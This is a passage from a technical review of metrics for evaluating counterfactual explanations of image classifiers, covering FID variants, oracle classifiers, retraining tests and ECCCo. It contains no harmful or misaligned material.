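This happens partly because opposite errors cancel out. In the two-class example, suppose an explainer changes images too little, so its images for class A have a mean of 0.5 instead of 0 and those for class B have a mean of 1.5 instead of 2. Each class then has an FID of 0.25. Together, the images have the correct mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25 instead of 2, so the pooled FID is only 0.09. More generally, if the real and generated sets contain the groups in the same proportions, the pooled FID can't exceed the weighted average of the groups' FIDs.

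Two other causes are likely. The groups at the ends contain fewer images than the whole set, and FID tends to be higher for small sets. The overall score also includes images with middling outputs and images that the explainer hardly had to change, which may look better. The published scores don't separate these causes. The scores of 46.9 and 56.3 are more relevant than 35.8 to how realistic the fully changed faces are.

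### Comparing counterfactuals with their own originals

Many studies compute FID between the counterfactuals and the original images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, which introduced ACE, argue that this biases the score because most pixels in a counterfactual are the same as in its original and dominate the comparison. An explainer that changes less therefore gets a better score, whether or not its changes look realistic.

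Their remedy is sFID. They split the dataset in two, generate counterfactuals for one part, and compute the FID between those counterfactuals and the other part. They repeat this ten times and report the mean. The table shows the effect on CelebA-HQ faces.

| Explainer | Smiling: FID | Smiling: sFID | Age: FID | Age: sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| ACE, L1 penalty | 3.2 | 20.2 | 5.3 | 21.7 |
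| ACE, L2 penalty | 6.9 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 28.2 |

For smiling, DiME's FID is 5.6 times that of ACE with the L1 penalty, but its sFID is only 1.4 times as high. ACE probably gained more from the overlap because it restores the original image outside a mask. For age, the order of DiME and ACE with the L2 penalty reverses when they are ranked by sFID instead of FID, although the difference in sFID is small.

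An experiment with ACE's intermediate images supports the same conclusion. Before the final repainting, these images contain visible artefacts. The diffusion model can remove them, but doing so alters other parts of the face. For age, the images with artefacts have a better FID than the cleaned ones (3.9 against 4.2) but a worse sFID (6.7 against 6.2).

Part of the increase from FID to sFID probably comes from the smaller sets that splitting the data produces, rather than from the overlap. On CelebA, which has many more photographs than CelebA-HQ, the smiling score of ACE with the L1 penalty rises only from 1.3 to 4.0. Scoring equally small sets against their own originals would show how much of the increase is due to size.

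Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem with pooled classes either. An explainer that changed nothing would have an sFID equal to the distance between two random halves of the real data, which is about the best possible score. Jeanneret and colleagues score only valid counterfactuals, which would exclude all of this explainer's images, but not those of an explainer that flipped decisions with invisible noise. A sound test needs to split the data and compare each class separately.

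The abbreviation "sFID" can also cause confusion. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) notes that in image generation, "sFID" means an FID computed from Inception's intermediate spatial features.

### Small sets score worse

Two random samples of real images never have exactly the same mean. With 100 images in each sample and a feature whose variance is 1, the squared difference between the means averages 0.02, even though the true difference is 0. FID sums this error across Inception's 2,048 features, and errors in estimating the covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million separate entries, add much more.

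*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this bias for Gaussian features when one distribution is known. For d features and n images, the worst-case bias is proportional to d²/n. With 2,048 features, d² is about 4.2 million, far more than the usual 50,000 images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives examples in which the standard calculation usually ranks two distributions in the wrong order, and proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

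Class-specific scores make the problem worse because they use fewer images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which is fewer than the number of features Inception produces. Sevellec and colleagues note that this makes their scores higher than those normally reported for generated images, and they use the scores only to compare methods under the same conditions. They did not test on ImageNet partly because its 50 validation images per class would be too few for reliable scores.

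An explainer's flip rate can also affect its FID by changing the number of images scored. If a study scores only valid counterfactuals, an explainer that flips half as many decisions has half as many images, which raises its FID even if the images look just as good. Sampling the same number of images for every explainer avoids this, though the valid counterfactuals may still come from images that were easy to flip.

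Since the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, a researcher can estimate it and subtract it. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) computes FID at several sample sizes, fits a straight line and extends it to an infinite sample. Chen and colleagues describe a simple version that uses a third of the images for one score and the remaining two-thirds for another:

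FID∞ ≈ 2 · FID(two-thirds) − FID(one-third).

If the smaller set has an FID of 40 and the larger one has an FID of 30, the estimate is 20. The proposed second-order method also removes the part of the bias that shrinks with 1/n², where n is the number of images. On ImageNet generators, it was about as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000.

Corrections work less well for the small sets common in medical imaging. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tested extrapolation on samples of 150 images and checked the results against the full-sample score. Extrapolation closed only 36 per cent of the gap between the small-sample and full-sample scores, probably because the bias no longer follows a straight line when there are far fewer images than features.

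### The choice of feature network

FID can only reflect differences that change the Inception network's features. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) compared a range of metrics with people's judgements of generated images. Scores based on Inception did not correlate strongly with those judgements except on CIFAR-10. They also favoured GANs over diffusion models, while scores based on networks trained without labels on large, varied image collections did not. This bias could easily affect a comparison between a GAN-based explainer, such as Singla and colleagues', and a diffusion explainer.

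*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews related criticisms, including evidence that FID depends on how well the generated images match ImageNet's mix of classes. This is a particular problem for faces, which are the most common test images for visual counterfactuals.

DINOv2, which was trained without labels, is a popular replacement for Inception, but it isn't better in every test. *Anomaly Score* (2023) measured the correlation between FID and how often people mistook generated images for real ones. A good metric should have a strong negative correlation, and FID's was −0.71 with Inception and −0.54 with DINOv2. The paper still favors DINOv2 because Inception does poorly on generators trained on ImageNet.

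In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They compared Stable Diffusion images with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A single direction, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, accounted for 24 per cent of the FID. When they increased the number of denoising steps, a model that rates individual images gave higher scores, but FID got worse. Two-thirds of the increase in FID came from this direction.

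Counterfactuals usually keep the composition of the original, so this effect should matter less for them. But another direction could dominate in the same way. For example, an explainer that slightly blurs every image when rebuilding it might have a poor FID even if its changes to the mouth or the heart are excellent. Lee and Kim's method could show whether the difference lies in the blur or in the edited feature.

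For medical images, one option is to train the feature network on similar images. *CLUE* (2025) fine-tunes Inception on endoscopic images of the ear before computing FID. This probably makes the features more relevant, but the scores are comparable only with others from the same network. The network may also learn the same shortcuts as the classifier. If it was trained on the hospital's X-rays from the earlier example, its features might reflect the marker more than the heart.

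Some studies take the features from the classifier being explained. Sevellec and colleagues do this for handwritten digits because ImageNet features suit them poorly. CounterFlow's source-class FID is 3,224.5 on the digits and 117.0 on CIFAR-10, but scores on such different scales can't be compared across datasets. A classifier's own features also leave out much of what it ignores. For the classifier that relies on the marker, a badly distorted heart might hardly change the score.

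### CMMD, IM1 and IM2

CMMD replaces both parts of FID. It takes features from CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), and compares the sets by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs no assumption that the features are Gaussian. It uses a kernel k, a similarity score that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *AtteConDA* (2026) writes out the calculation, which amounts to

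CMMD² = average k within the real set + average k within the generated set − 2 · average k between the sets.

With averages of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The averages leave out each image's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate unbiased at any sample size.

According to *M3-Score* (2026), the paper that introduced CMMD showed that FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and improve when images are distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently. *M3-Score* adds that CMMD may be a poor choice for X-rays because it relies on CLIP, which learned from natural images and lacks the knowledge to judge anatomy and disease.

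CMMD can detect some differences that FID misses. In the two-class example, images whose feature follows a single bell curve with mean 1 and variance 2 have a pooled FID of 0, even though the real data's distribution has a different shape. But an explainer that changes nothing and one that converts every image perfectly both reproduce the pooled data's distribution, so CMMD can't tell them apart either.

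IM1 and IM2, which Van Looveren and Klaise proposed in 2019, score each counterfactual individually. They use autoencoders, on the assumption that an autoencoder rebuilds an image well only if it resembles the training data. For a counterfactual c,

IM1 = ‖c − AE_target(c)‖² / (‖c − AE_source(c)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_target(c) − AE_all(c)‖² / (‖c‖₁ + ε).

The three autoencoders are trained on the target class, the source class and all the data, respectively, and ε again prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both scores. An IM1 below 1 means the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the image better than the source-class one.

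Hvilshøj and colleagues tested these scores and FID on three explainers. Two were gradient searches: the plain version from Wachter and colleagues, and one guided by an autoencoder. Both tended to make small changes that were hard to recognise. The third, ECINN, uses a generative model and made larger, more realistic changes.

| Images | Score | Plain gradient search | Guided gradient search | ECINN |
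|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | IM1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Digits | IM2 × 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Digits | FID | 50.2 | 308.4 | 90.7 |
| Faces | IM1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Faces | IM2 × 100 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Faces | FID | 205.6 | 484.1 | 98.4 |

IM1 and IM2 correctly rank ECINN first on digits but hardly distinguish the explainers on faces. FID correctly ranks ECINN first on faces, but wrongly gives plain gradient search the best score on digits. Hvilshøj and colleagues write that both gradient methods beat ECINN on FID for digits, although their figures show this only for the plain search. They suspect the reason is that tiny changes to an image barely affect the features or their averages. The reference set probably contributes too, since they compare the counterfactuals with test images from all classes, the same images the explainers started from.

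IM1 and IM2 also gave misleading scores to individual images. An almost completely black image had a better IM2 score than a recognisable 8, presumably because an empty image is easy to rebuild. A 7 had an IM1 score twice as good as that of an equally realistic 0. Scaling the pixels from 0 to 1 instead of from −0.5 to 0.5 raised ECINN's IM2 (× 100) from 0.17 to 1.47 for the same counterfactuals. Comparing 1.47 with the guided search's 0.53, which was calculated on the −0.5 to 0.5 scale, would wrongly make ECINN look worse.

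### What FID can't detect

The standard FID calculation does not use the classifier being explained. Singla and colleagues use the classifier to sort images into groups, but the distance within each group depends only on Inception's features. On the age task, their explainer's overall FID was better without the KL term (44.9), which directly checks the classifier's output, than with the term at its standard weight (53.4).

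Sevellec and colleagues applied CounterFlow to a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without its usual input scaling. The classifier's accuracy was 94.8 per cent with scaling and 86.3 per cent without it, so the two versions must disagree on at least 8.5 per cent of the test images. The target-class FID only changed from 62.5 to 64.0. This small difference does not show whether the counterfactuals reflect where the two versions disagree.

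A target-class FID can favour the less faithful explanation. In the hospital example, wide hearts and bright markers mostly occur together, so an explainer that adds the marker and also widens the heart will score better than one that adds only the marker, even though the classifier hardly uses the heart.

FID is also a poor guide to the quality of any single counterfactual. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the target class. If 999 of 1,000 counterfactuals match that distribution exactly and the last has a value of 10, far outside anything real, the FID of the whole set is about 0.002. If these were X-rays, a doctor shown the last one could not tell from the score that it was unrealistic.

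## Telling a meaningful change from an adversarial one

An explainer that only adds imperceptible noise can do well on both FID and the flip rate. Most researchers would call its counterfactuals failures, but there is a serious argument that they are faithful:

1. An explanation should report what the classifier responds to.
2. Image classifiers respond to imperceptible patterns.
3. A counterfactual made of those patterns is therefore faithful.

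### Noise as an explanation

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples seem to be closely related mathematically. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that the minimisation behind gradient search can produce both. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls the two formally equivalent and raises the question of why one seems to explain and the other doesn't. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of both kinds coincide, and put upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

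According to Freiesleben, a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be farther away but must be misclassified. In one of his examples, a loan applicant claims two more pets than she has, and the bank's system approves the loan. The change is adversarial because nothing about the applicant herself is different. But it is also easy to understand, and the bank would want to know that its system counts pets. A misclassification is a fault in the classifier and doesn't make the explanation unfaithful.

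The first premise is ambiguous because a classifier can respond to a pattern in one particular image, or it can have learned to respond to that pattern across many images. A security team cares about the first sense. If invisible noise changes a scan's classification from "not enlarged" to "enlarged", the deployed classifier has that weakness, and the noise demonstrates it exactly. Someone who wants to know what the classifier learned from its training data needs the second sense, which is also what Altmeyer and colleagues mean by faithfulness.

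The second premise is true of ordinary image classifiers, but researchers disagree about why. Freiesleben summarises several accounts. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) held that adversarial examples lie in regions where real images hardly ever occur. Tanay and Griffin (2016) placed them slightly outside the real data, near a tilted decision boundary. If either account is right, the patterns matter little for the classifier's decisions on real images. Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of many networks, as in the earlier example where 50,000 tiny pixel changes add up. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that the patterns are real features of the training data that predict the label well but that people don't use.

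One reply to the argument is that an adversarial change shows only how one set of weights behaves at one point, not a regularity that the classifier has learned. This reply holds if either Szegedy's or Tanay and Griffin's account of adversarial examples is right. It fails for the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because those are learned regularities, and a counterfactual made of them would be faithful even though people couldn't interpret it.

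Training another classifier on the same data can partly test whether the reply applies to a given counterfactual. The second classifier should also pick up a regularity that the first one learned from the data, but it is unlikely to share a quirk of the first one's weights.

### Oracles and label variation

An oracle classifier is a second classifier that judges whether a counterfactual has really taken on the target class. Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score in 2021:

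oracle score = (1/|C|) Σ 1[f(c) = o(c)].

Here o is the oracle, C is the set of counterfactuals, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The metric covers only counterfactuals that changed the classifier's decision. The table shows the reported results for the three explainers from the FID comparison.

| Images | Plain gradient search | Guided gradient search | ECINN |
|---|---|---|---|
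| Digits, pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | 73.4% | 37.7% | 93.1% |
| The same digits, pixels from 0 to 1 | 48.3% | 38.5% | 91.9% |
| Faces, with or without makeup | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

The score ranks ECINN first every time, whereas FID, IM1 and IM2 do not. But plain gradient search makes changes that people can hardly recognise, and the oracle still agreed with 73 per cent of them on digits. On faces, gradient search scored within about seven points of ECINN. Hvilshøj and colleagues base the score on the assumption that tiny adversarial changes are very specific to one model, but these figures only partly fit that assumption. They acknowledge that an attack on the classifier may also work on the oracle.

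The second row shows scores for the same counterfactuals under new models trained on rescaled pixels. ECINN's score hardly changed, but the score for plain gradient search fell by 25 points. For faint changes, the result evidently depends a lot on the choice of oracle, so it is safer to use several.

The label variation score, from the same paper, uses a separate oracle o_l for each label l, such as "makeup" or "smiling":

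LVS_l = (1/|X|) Σ JS(o_l(x), o_l(x′)).

X is the set of test images. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities by averaging the KL divergence of each from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. The divergence is 0.78 if the makeup oracle's output rises from 0.04 to 0.97, but only 0.002 if it rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

When the explainers added or removed makeup, ECINN had a large effect on the labels "makeup", "lipstick" and "attractive" and a small one on "smiling" and "high cheekbones". Guided gradient search had a smaller effect on all the labels, which suggests that its changes were specific to the classifier. Readers have to decide which labels should be allowed to change, since lipstick naturally goes with makeup. The score also can't detect changes in unlabelled attributes.

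FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset, shows how much the choice of oracle matters. Ten pixels in the top-left corner determine the label, and the handwritten digit is irrelevant. ECINN's counterfactuals had a high label variation score for the planted label and zero for the digit. Their oracle score was 99.98 per cent, but an oracle trained to recognise the digits would have found no change in the same images.

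### Seven classifiers, one of them random

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used several oracles at once and measured oracle target accuracy:

OTA = (1/|X|) Σ 1[o(x′) = y_target].

Unlike the oracle score, this score includes attempts that failed to flip the classifier being explained. A diffusion explainer was tested on 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes, mainly turning each class into a similar one, such as cheetahs into leopards. One of the classifiers, Madry, is adversarially robust, meaning it was trained to resist small adversarial changes. Another was an untrained AlexNet, a standard image network, with random weights.

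Because the gradients of ordinary classifiers are noisy, the explainer follows the robust classifier's gradient, projected to within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier being explained. Väth and colleagues call this cone projection and also ran the tests without it. The oracle columns in the table show the average target accuracy when the other trained classifiers served as oracles.

| Classifier explained | Flip rate | Oracles | Flip rate, no helper | Oracles, no helper |
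|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (robust) | 84% | 71% | 84% | 71% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 38% | 98% | 7% |
| UNet encoder | 99% | 49% | 95% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95% | 40% | 83% | 8% |
| Swin-L | 90% | 45% | 71% | 12% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 13% | 57% | 2% |
| AlexNet, random weights | 0% | 19% | 0% | 1% |

The robust classifier has by far the highest oracle accuracy, about 70 per cent, although it is the least accurate of the trained classifiers whose accuracy is reported (57.9 per cent, against 87.8 for ConvNeXt-L). Its scores are the same in both halves of the table because it is the helper.

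Väth and colleagues conclude that most of the other flips are adversarial. They add that low oracle scores shouldn't count against the explainer, because the scores show users that these classifiers rely on features that don't really matter for the class. They may be right, but the scores would be just as low if the explainer had found quirks in the weights that play no part in ordinary decisions.

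The random network serves as a control because it has learned nothing. Any change of class in its counterfactual images must therefore come from the explainer. The oracles still assigned nearly 20 per cent of these images to the target class. Väth and colleagues attribute this to the helper, without which the figure falls to about 1 per cent. The figure also falls to about 6 per cent when the target class is dissimilar to the original, such as guacamole for an image of a cheetah.

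The placebo result also casts doubt on the trained classifiers' scores. AlexNet's oracle accuracy drops from 38 to 7 per cent without the helper, so much of what looked like a meaningful change probably came from what the robust classifier had learned about leopards. For SimCLR, the robust oracle assigned 20 per cent of the images to the target class but agreed with SimCLR on only 5 per cent. The oracle therefore assigned at least 15 per cent of the images to the target class when SimCLR assigned them to another class.

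As a simple fix, Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every image that fails to flip the prediction of the classifier being explained. This would remove all the random network's images. But for a trained classifier, the images that remain would still contain whatever the helper added.

The average LPIPS distance from the original image was 0.29 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.26 for the random network used as a control, so much of the visible change has little to do with what ConvNeXt-L has learned.

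Even if a test with a random network gives a clean result, the explainer may still contribute to the changes seen with the real classifier. In the hospital example, the generative model widens the heart whenever the marker brightens. A random network doesn't consistently push the images towards the marker, so they might show no change in the heart, while the images for the real classifier still would.

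### Testing on a retrained classifier

Bender and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, test counterfactuals on a distilled copy, a new network that starts from different random weights and learns to reproduce the original classifier's outputs. The non-adversarial rate is

NA = (number that flip both classifiers) / (number that flip the original).

Distillation suits an audit better than retraining on the labels because the copy learns what this classifier does rather than how to do the task. The table gives results for two smile classifiers. For the second, the researchers added a copyright tag to the corner of the training photographs so that it correlated with smiling. SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer) is their own explainer.

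| Explainer | Plain photographs: flip rate | Plain photographs: NA | With tag: flip rate | With tag: NA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

With the tag, DiME flips the original classifier in 88.5 per cent of attempts but flips both classifiers in only 11 per cent. Judged on flip rate alone, DiME would have looked almost as good as SCE. The comparison somewhat favours SCE, because SCE searches with gradients from its own distilled copy, which is made smoother to avoid adversarial changes.

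The non-adversarial rate can be misleading because it leaves out failed attempts. On a set of synthetic squares, ACE has a non-adversarial rate of 100 per cent but flips only 3.4 per cent of the images. Bender and colleagues (2026) also report a non-adversarial flip rate, which is the share of all original images that have a counterfactual that flips both classifiers.

That paper also describes a more basic weakness. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data passes the test even if it changes nothing meaningful. SCE's non-adversarial rate was 96.5 per cent for blond hair, yet many of its unselected samples had masks or textures that don't look like part of a real face. Bender and colleagues cite these as edits the rate fails to penalise. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about adversarial patterns, such failures should be common.

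*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* approaches retraining from a practical angle. A bank may retrain its model after advising an applicant, who then follows the advice and is refused again. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) define the invalidation rate of a counterfactual x_c as

IV(x_c) = E[1[F(x_c; θ′) ≠ F(x_c; θ)]],

the share of retrained models, with weights θ′, that disagree with the original model's decision on x_c. They trained 100 new networks with one record missing from the training data and another 100 with different random starting weights. The data were tables of credit, medical and similar records, not images. In each cell below, the first figure is for the missing record and the second for the new starting weights.

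| Search method | German credit | Seizures | Fetal heart traces | Home-equity credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 change | 36% / 56% | 64% / 77% | 48% / 49% | 55% / 61% |
| Projected gradient descent | 28% / 61% | 94% / 94% | 4% / 9% | 4% / 11% |
| Latent search | 20% / 35% | 16% / 11% | 0% / 6% | 5% / 15% |
| Smallest L2 change, then Stable Neighbor Search | 0% / 6% | 2% / 13% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

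Projected gradient descent comes from research on adversarial examples. On the seizure data, 94 per cent of the counterfactuals it produced failed after a single training record was removed, so they can hardly reflect what the model learned from the data as a whole.

Making a larger change to the input doesn't reliably prevent invalidation. Distance from the original input explained at most 17 per cent of the variation in invalidation, and about 5 per cent or less on most of the datasets. Black and colleagues prove that in a deep network, moving a point further past one part of the boundary can bring it closer to another part. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, searches near an existing counterfactual for a point where the model is confident and its output changes slowly.

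A counterfactual that isn't adversarial can also fail after retraining. In the hospital example, suppose the retrained classifier has a marker weight of 5.8 instead of 6. The boundary for the patient with a ratio of 0.45 and no marker then moves from a brightness of 0.533 to 0.552. A counterfactual with a brightness of 0.54 flips the original classifier's prediction but not the new one's, although both classifiers rely on the marker in nearly the same way. A counterfactual with a brightness of 0.60 flips both predictions. Comparing explainers at similar levels of confidence would avoid penalising those that stop just past the boundary.

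### Realism, stability and alignment

Bender and colleagues' 2026 definition of faithfulness requires realism (the counterfactual lies on the data manifold, the set of realistic images), stability (realistic images very near it also receive the new class) and alignment (the change is perpendicular to the local decision boundary). They write that nobody can check these conditions directly when the manifold is unknown and the images have many dimensions. Their substitutes include the non-adversarial rate and a check of whether the explainer changes the classifier's dominant feature.

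Realism depends on how the image compares with the data, not on the classifier, so on its own it is a condition for plausibility. There is still some reason to include it in a test of faithfulness, because a classifier's output for an image unlike anything in its training data may be poor evidence of how it classifies real images.

Stability involves the classifier, and it addresses the complaint that an adversarial change reveals only one point. But it also increases with distance from the boundary, whatever caused that distance. In the hospital example, the misleading image, with a wide heart and a marker at 0.6, is more stable than the one with the same marker and an unchanged heart because it lies 2.5 times as far past the boundary.

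Alignment comes closest to what most people mean by faithfulness, since it measures whether the change follows the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive, but an adversarial change can follow that direction too. In the example with 50,000 pixels, if all the weights have the same size, the adversarial shift is perpendicular to the boundary and has a cosine of 1.

That shift would also pass a stability test that uses only random noise. It raises the score from −3.2 to 1.8, and random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.02, so almost every noisy version keeps the new class. Reversing the shift requires input changes chosen using the classifier's weights. A realism requirement might exclude the shift, but Bender and colleagues argued in 2025 that classifiers have spurious local variations even among realistic images.

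### A classifier that relies on a watermark

For the earlier patient with a narrow heart and no hospital marker, a faithful counterfactual brightens the marker fully and leaves the heart unchanged. The table compares this image with three others that also flip the decision. The oracle learned from other hospitals' X-rays, where the marker is unrelated to heart size, while the retrained classifier learned from the same X-rays as the original.

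| Counterfactual | Oracle says "enlarged" | Labels that vary | Retrained classifier flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright marker, same heart | no | marker | yes |
| Faint marker, wide heart | yes | marker and heart | yes |
| Noise specific to the original's weights | no | neither | no |
| Noise that uses a pattern in the training data | uncertain | uncertain | yes |

The oracle rejects the faithful counterfactual and accepts the misleading one with the wide heart. The marker edit is an adversarial example by Väth and colleagues' criterion, because it changes the classifier's decision but not the true class. An oracle trained on the same X-rays as the classifier would probably have learned the marker too and would accept both images.

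Label variation describes both images correctly, as long as someone has labelled the marker. The usual reading is still wrong here, because it relies on the target label, heart size, changing most. The score also can't show which of the two changes in the second image flipped the decision.

The retrained classifier's prediction correctly flips for the marker edit and stays the same for noise specific to the original's weights. But it also flips for the wide heart, because of the faint marker in that image, and for any noise that transfers between the two classifiers.

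A flip in the retrained classifier but not in the oracle therefore suggests that the classifiers trained on these X-rays share a shortcut. An auditor can usually tell whether the shortcut is something visible by looking at the image, and could then retrain on the same X-rays with the markers cropped out. If the marker edit flips classifiers trained with the markers but not those trained without them, the classifier learned to use the marker from the training data.

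## The trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness

An explainer that never uses the classifier, such as CycleGAN, can produce very realistic images. Singla and colleagues compared CycleGAN with their own explainer and with xGEM in a study of chest X-rays. The validity scores use their 0.8 margin, and the FID columns show each explainer's FID divided by CycleGAN's.

| Finding | Explainer | Validity | FID, adding the finding | FID, removing it |
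|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | Singla and colleagues | 0.91 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Cardiomegaly | xGEM | 0.91 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Cardiomegaly | CycleGAN | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Pleural effusion | Singla and colleagues | 0.97 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Pleural effusion | xGEM | 0.97 | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| Pleural effusion | CycleGAN | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Oedema | Singla and colleagues | 0.98 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Oedema | xGEM | 0.66 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
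| Oedema | CycleGAN | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |

CycleGAN has the best (lowest) FID for every finding but passes the validity test for only about half of the X-rays. xGEM matches the validity of Singla's explainer on two findings, but its FIDs are two to three times as high, and it is worse on both measures for oedema. So the choice between realism and validity is between CycleGAN and Singla's explainer.

Dividing by CycleGAN's score removes the absolute scale. The ratio of 4.3 for cardiomegaly would mean an FID of 43 if CycleGAN scored 10, and 172 if it scored 40. The ratios also can't be compared between findings, because the ratio for oedema could be lower because CycleGAN did worse on that finding.

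The trade-off may also be smaller than it looks. The FID compares the counterfactuals with the original images, and CycleGAN may have left many of its invalid images almost unchanged, which would improve its score. Comparing only valid counterfactuals with real X-rays of the target class would show how much of CycleGAN's advantage comes from realism.

### The classifier's implied picture of a class

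Plausibility and faithfulness can still conflict when a counterfactual is both valid and realistic. The classifier may have learned an unrealistic representation of the target class, which a realistic image would hide.

Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90 per cent accuracy. They used three explainers to turn a 9 into a 7. Plain gradient search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which greedily changes pixels to make the classifier more confident, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, returned a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so validity can't show which one best reflects what the network has learned. REVISE's image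 may look like a 7 because the autoencoder has learned what sevens look like.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define a faithful counterfactual as a draw from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution of target-class inputs implied by the classifier's own weights θ. To get this distribution, they use the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. The energy E(x | y⁺) of an image is minus its logit for the target class, and images with low energy count as likely:

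p_θ(x | y⁺) ∝ e^(−E(x | y⁺)).

For the X-ray classifier with two readable features, let the logit for "enlarged" be the score s = 0.2h + 6m − 3 and the logit for "not enlarged" be 0. Suppose the cardiothoracic ratio can range from 0.40 to 0.65 and the marker brightness from 0 to 1. Draws from the implied distribution then have an average marker brightness of 0.84 and an average ratio of 0.545, just above the midpoint of its range, 0.525. The classifier's implied picture of an enlarged heart therefore has a bright marker and a heart of almost any width.

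The example also shows a weakness in the definition, which depends only on where the counterfactual ends up, not on what changed to get there. With the same bright marker, a ratio of 0.60 is 1.8 times as likely under this distribution as a ratio of 0.45, so an explainer that needlessly widens the heart can still produce a faithful counterfactual in this sense. A separate penalty on distance is needed to discourage the unnecessary change.

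The classifier's probabilities also don't determine its energies. Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its probabilities. For example, replacing logits of s and 0 with s/2 and −s/2 lowers the average marker brightness in the implied distribution from 0.84 to 0.72. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every image can imply different distributions for a class. Training a joint energy model (JEM) reduces this arbitrariness, because it also lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of generated ones.

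### ECCCo

The explainer that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), needs no generative model. It searches for the input x′ that minimises

loss(f(x′), y⁺) + λ₁ · cost(x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃ · Ω(x′).

The first two terms are the same as in plain gradient search. The energy term moves x′ towards inputs that are typical of the target class according to the classifier itself.

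The last term, Ω, comes from conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of reasonable labels for an input. The method takes held-out examples with known labels and, for each one, records 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If 90 per cent of these scores are at most 0.7 and the allowed error rate is 10 per cent, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for two digits gets both labels, while an image with 0.95 and 0.05 gets only the first. Ω is a smooth penalty on the size of the set, so it moves x′ away from ambiguous inputs.

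ECCCo continues searching after the decision changes, until the gradient is close to zero, because Altmeyer and colleagues expect counterfactuals near the boundary to be implausible in general. This stopping rule fits their definition of faithfulness, but the resulting counterfactual gives little information about where the boundary lies.

To score counterfactuals, they first generate examples from the classifier by Langevin sampling. This starts from random values and repeats the step

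x ← x − (ε²/2) · ∇E(x | y⁺) + ε · r,

where r is random noise. (The published formula leaves out the gradient sign ∇.) Each step lowers the energy, while the noise keeps the samples spread out. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples. Implausibility is the average distance to real examples of the target class. Both use Euclidean distance for tabular data and a measure of structural dissimilarity for images.

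The next table lists unfaithfulness, then implausibility, and lower is better for both. ECCCo+ is a variant of ECCCo that searches only along the data's main directions of variation, found by principal component analysis. GMSC ("Give Me Some Credit") is a dataset about borrowers in financial distress. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and LeNet-5 are ordinary networks. For the housing and credit data, each classifier is an ensemble of five networks.

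| Data and classifier | ECCCo | ECCCo+ | REVISE | Plain gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, MLP | 3.69 / 1.94 | 3.88 / 1.20 | 3.96 / 0.58 | 4.04 / 1.13 |
| California housing, JEM | 1.40 / 0.69 | 1.28 / 0.60 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 1.71 / 0.99 |
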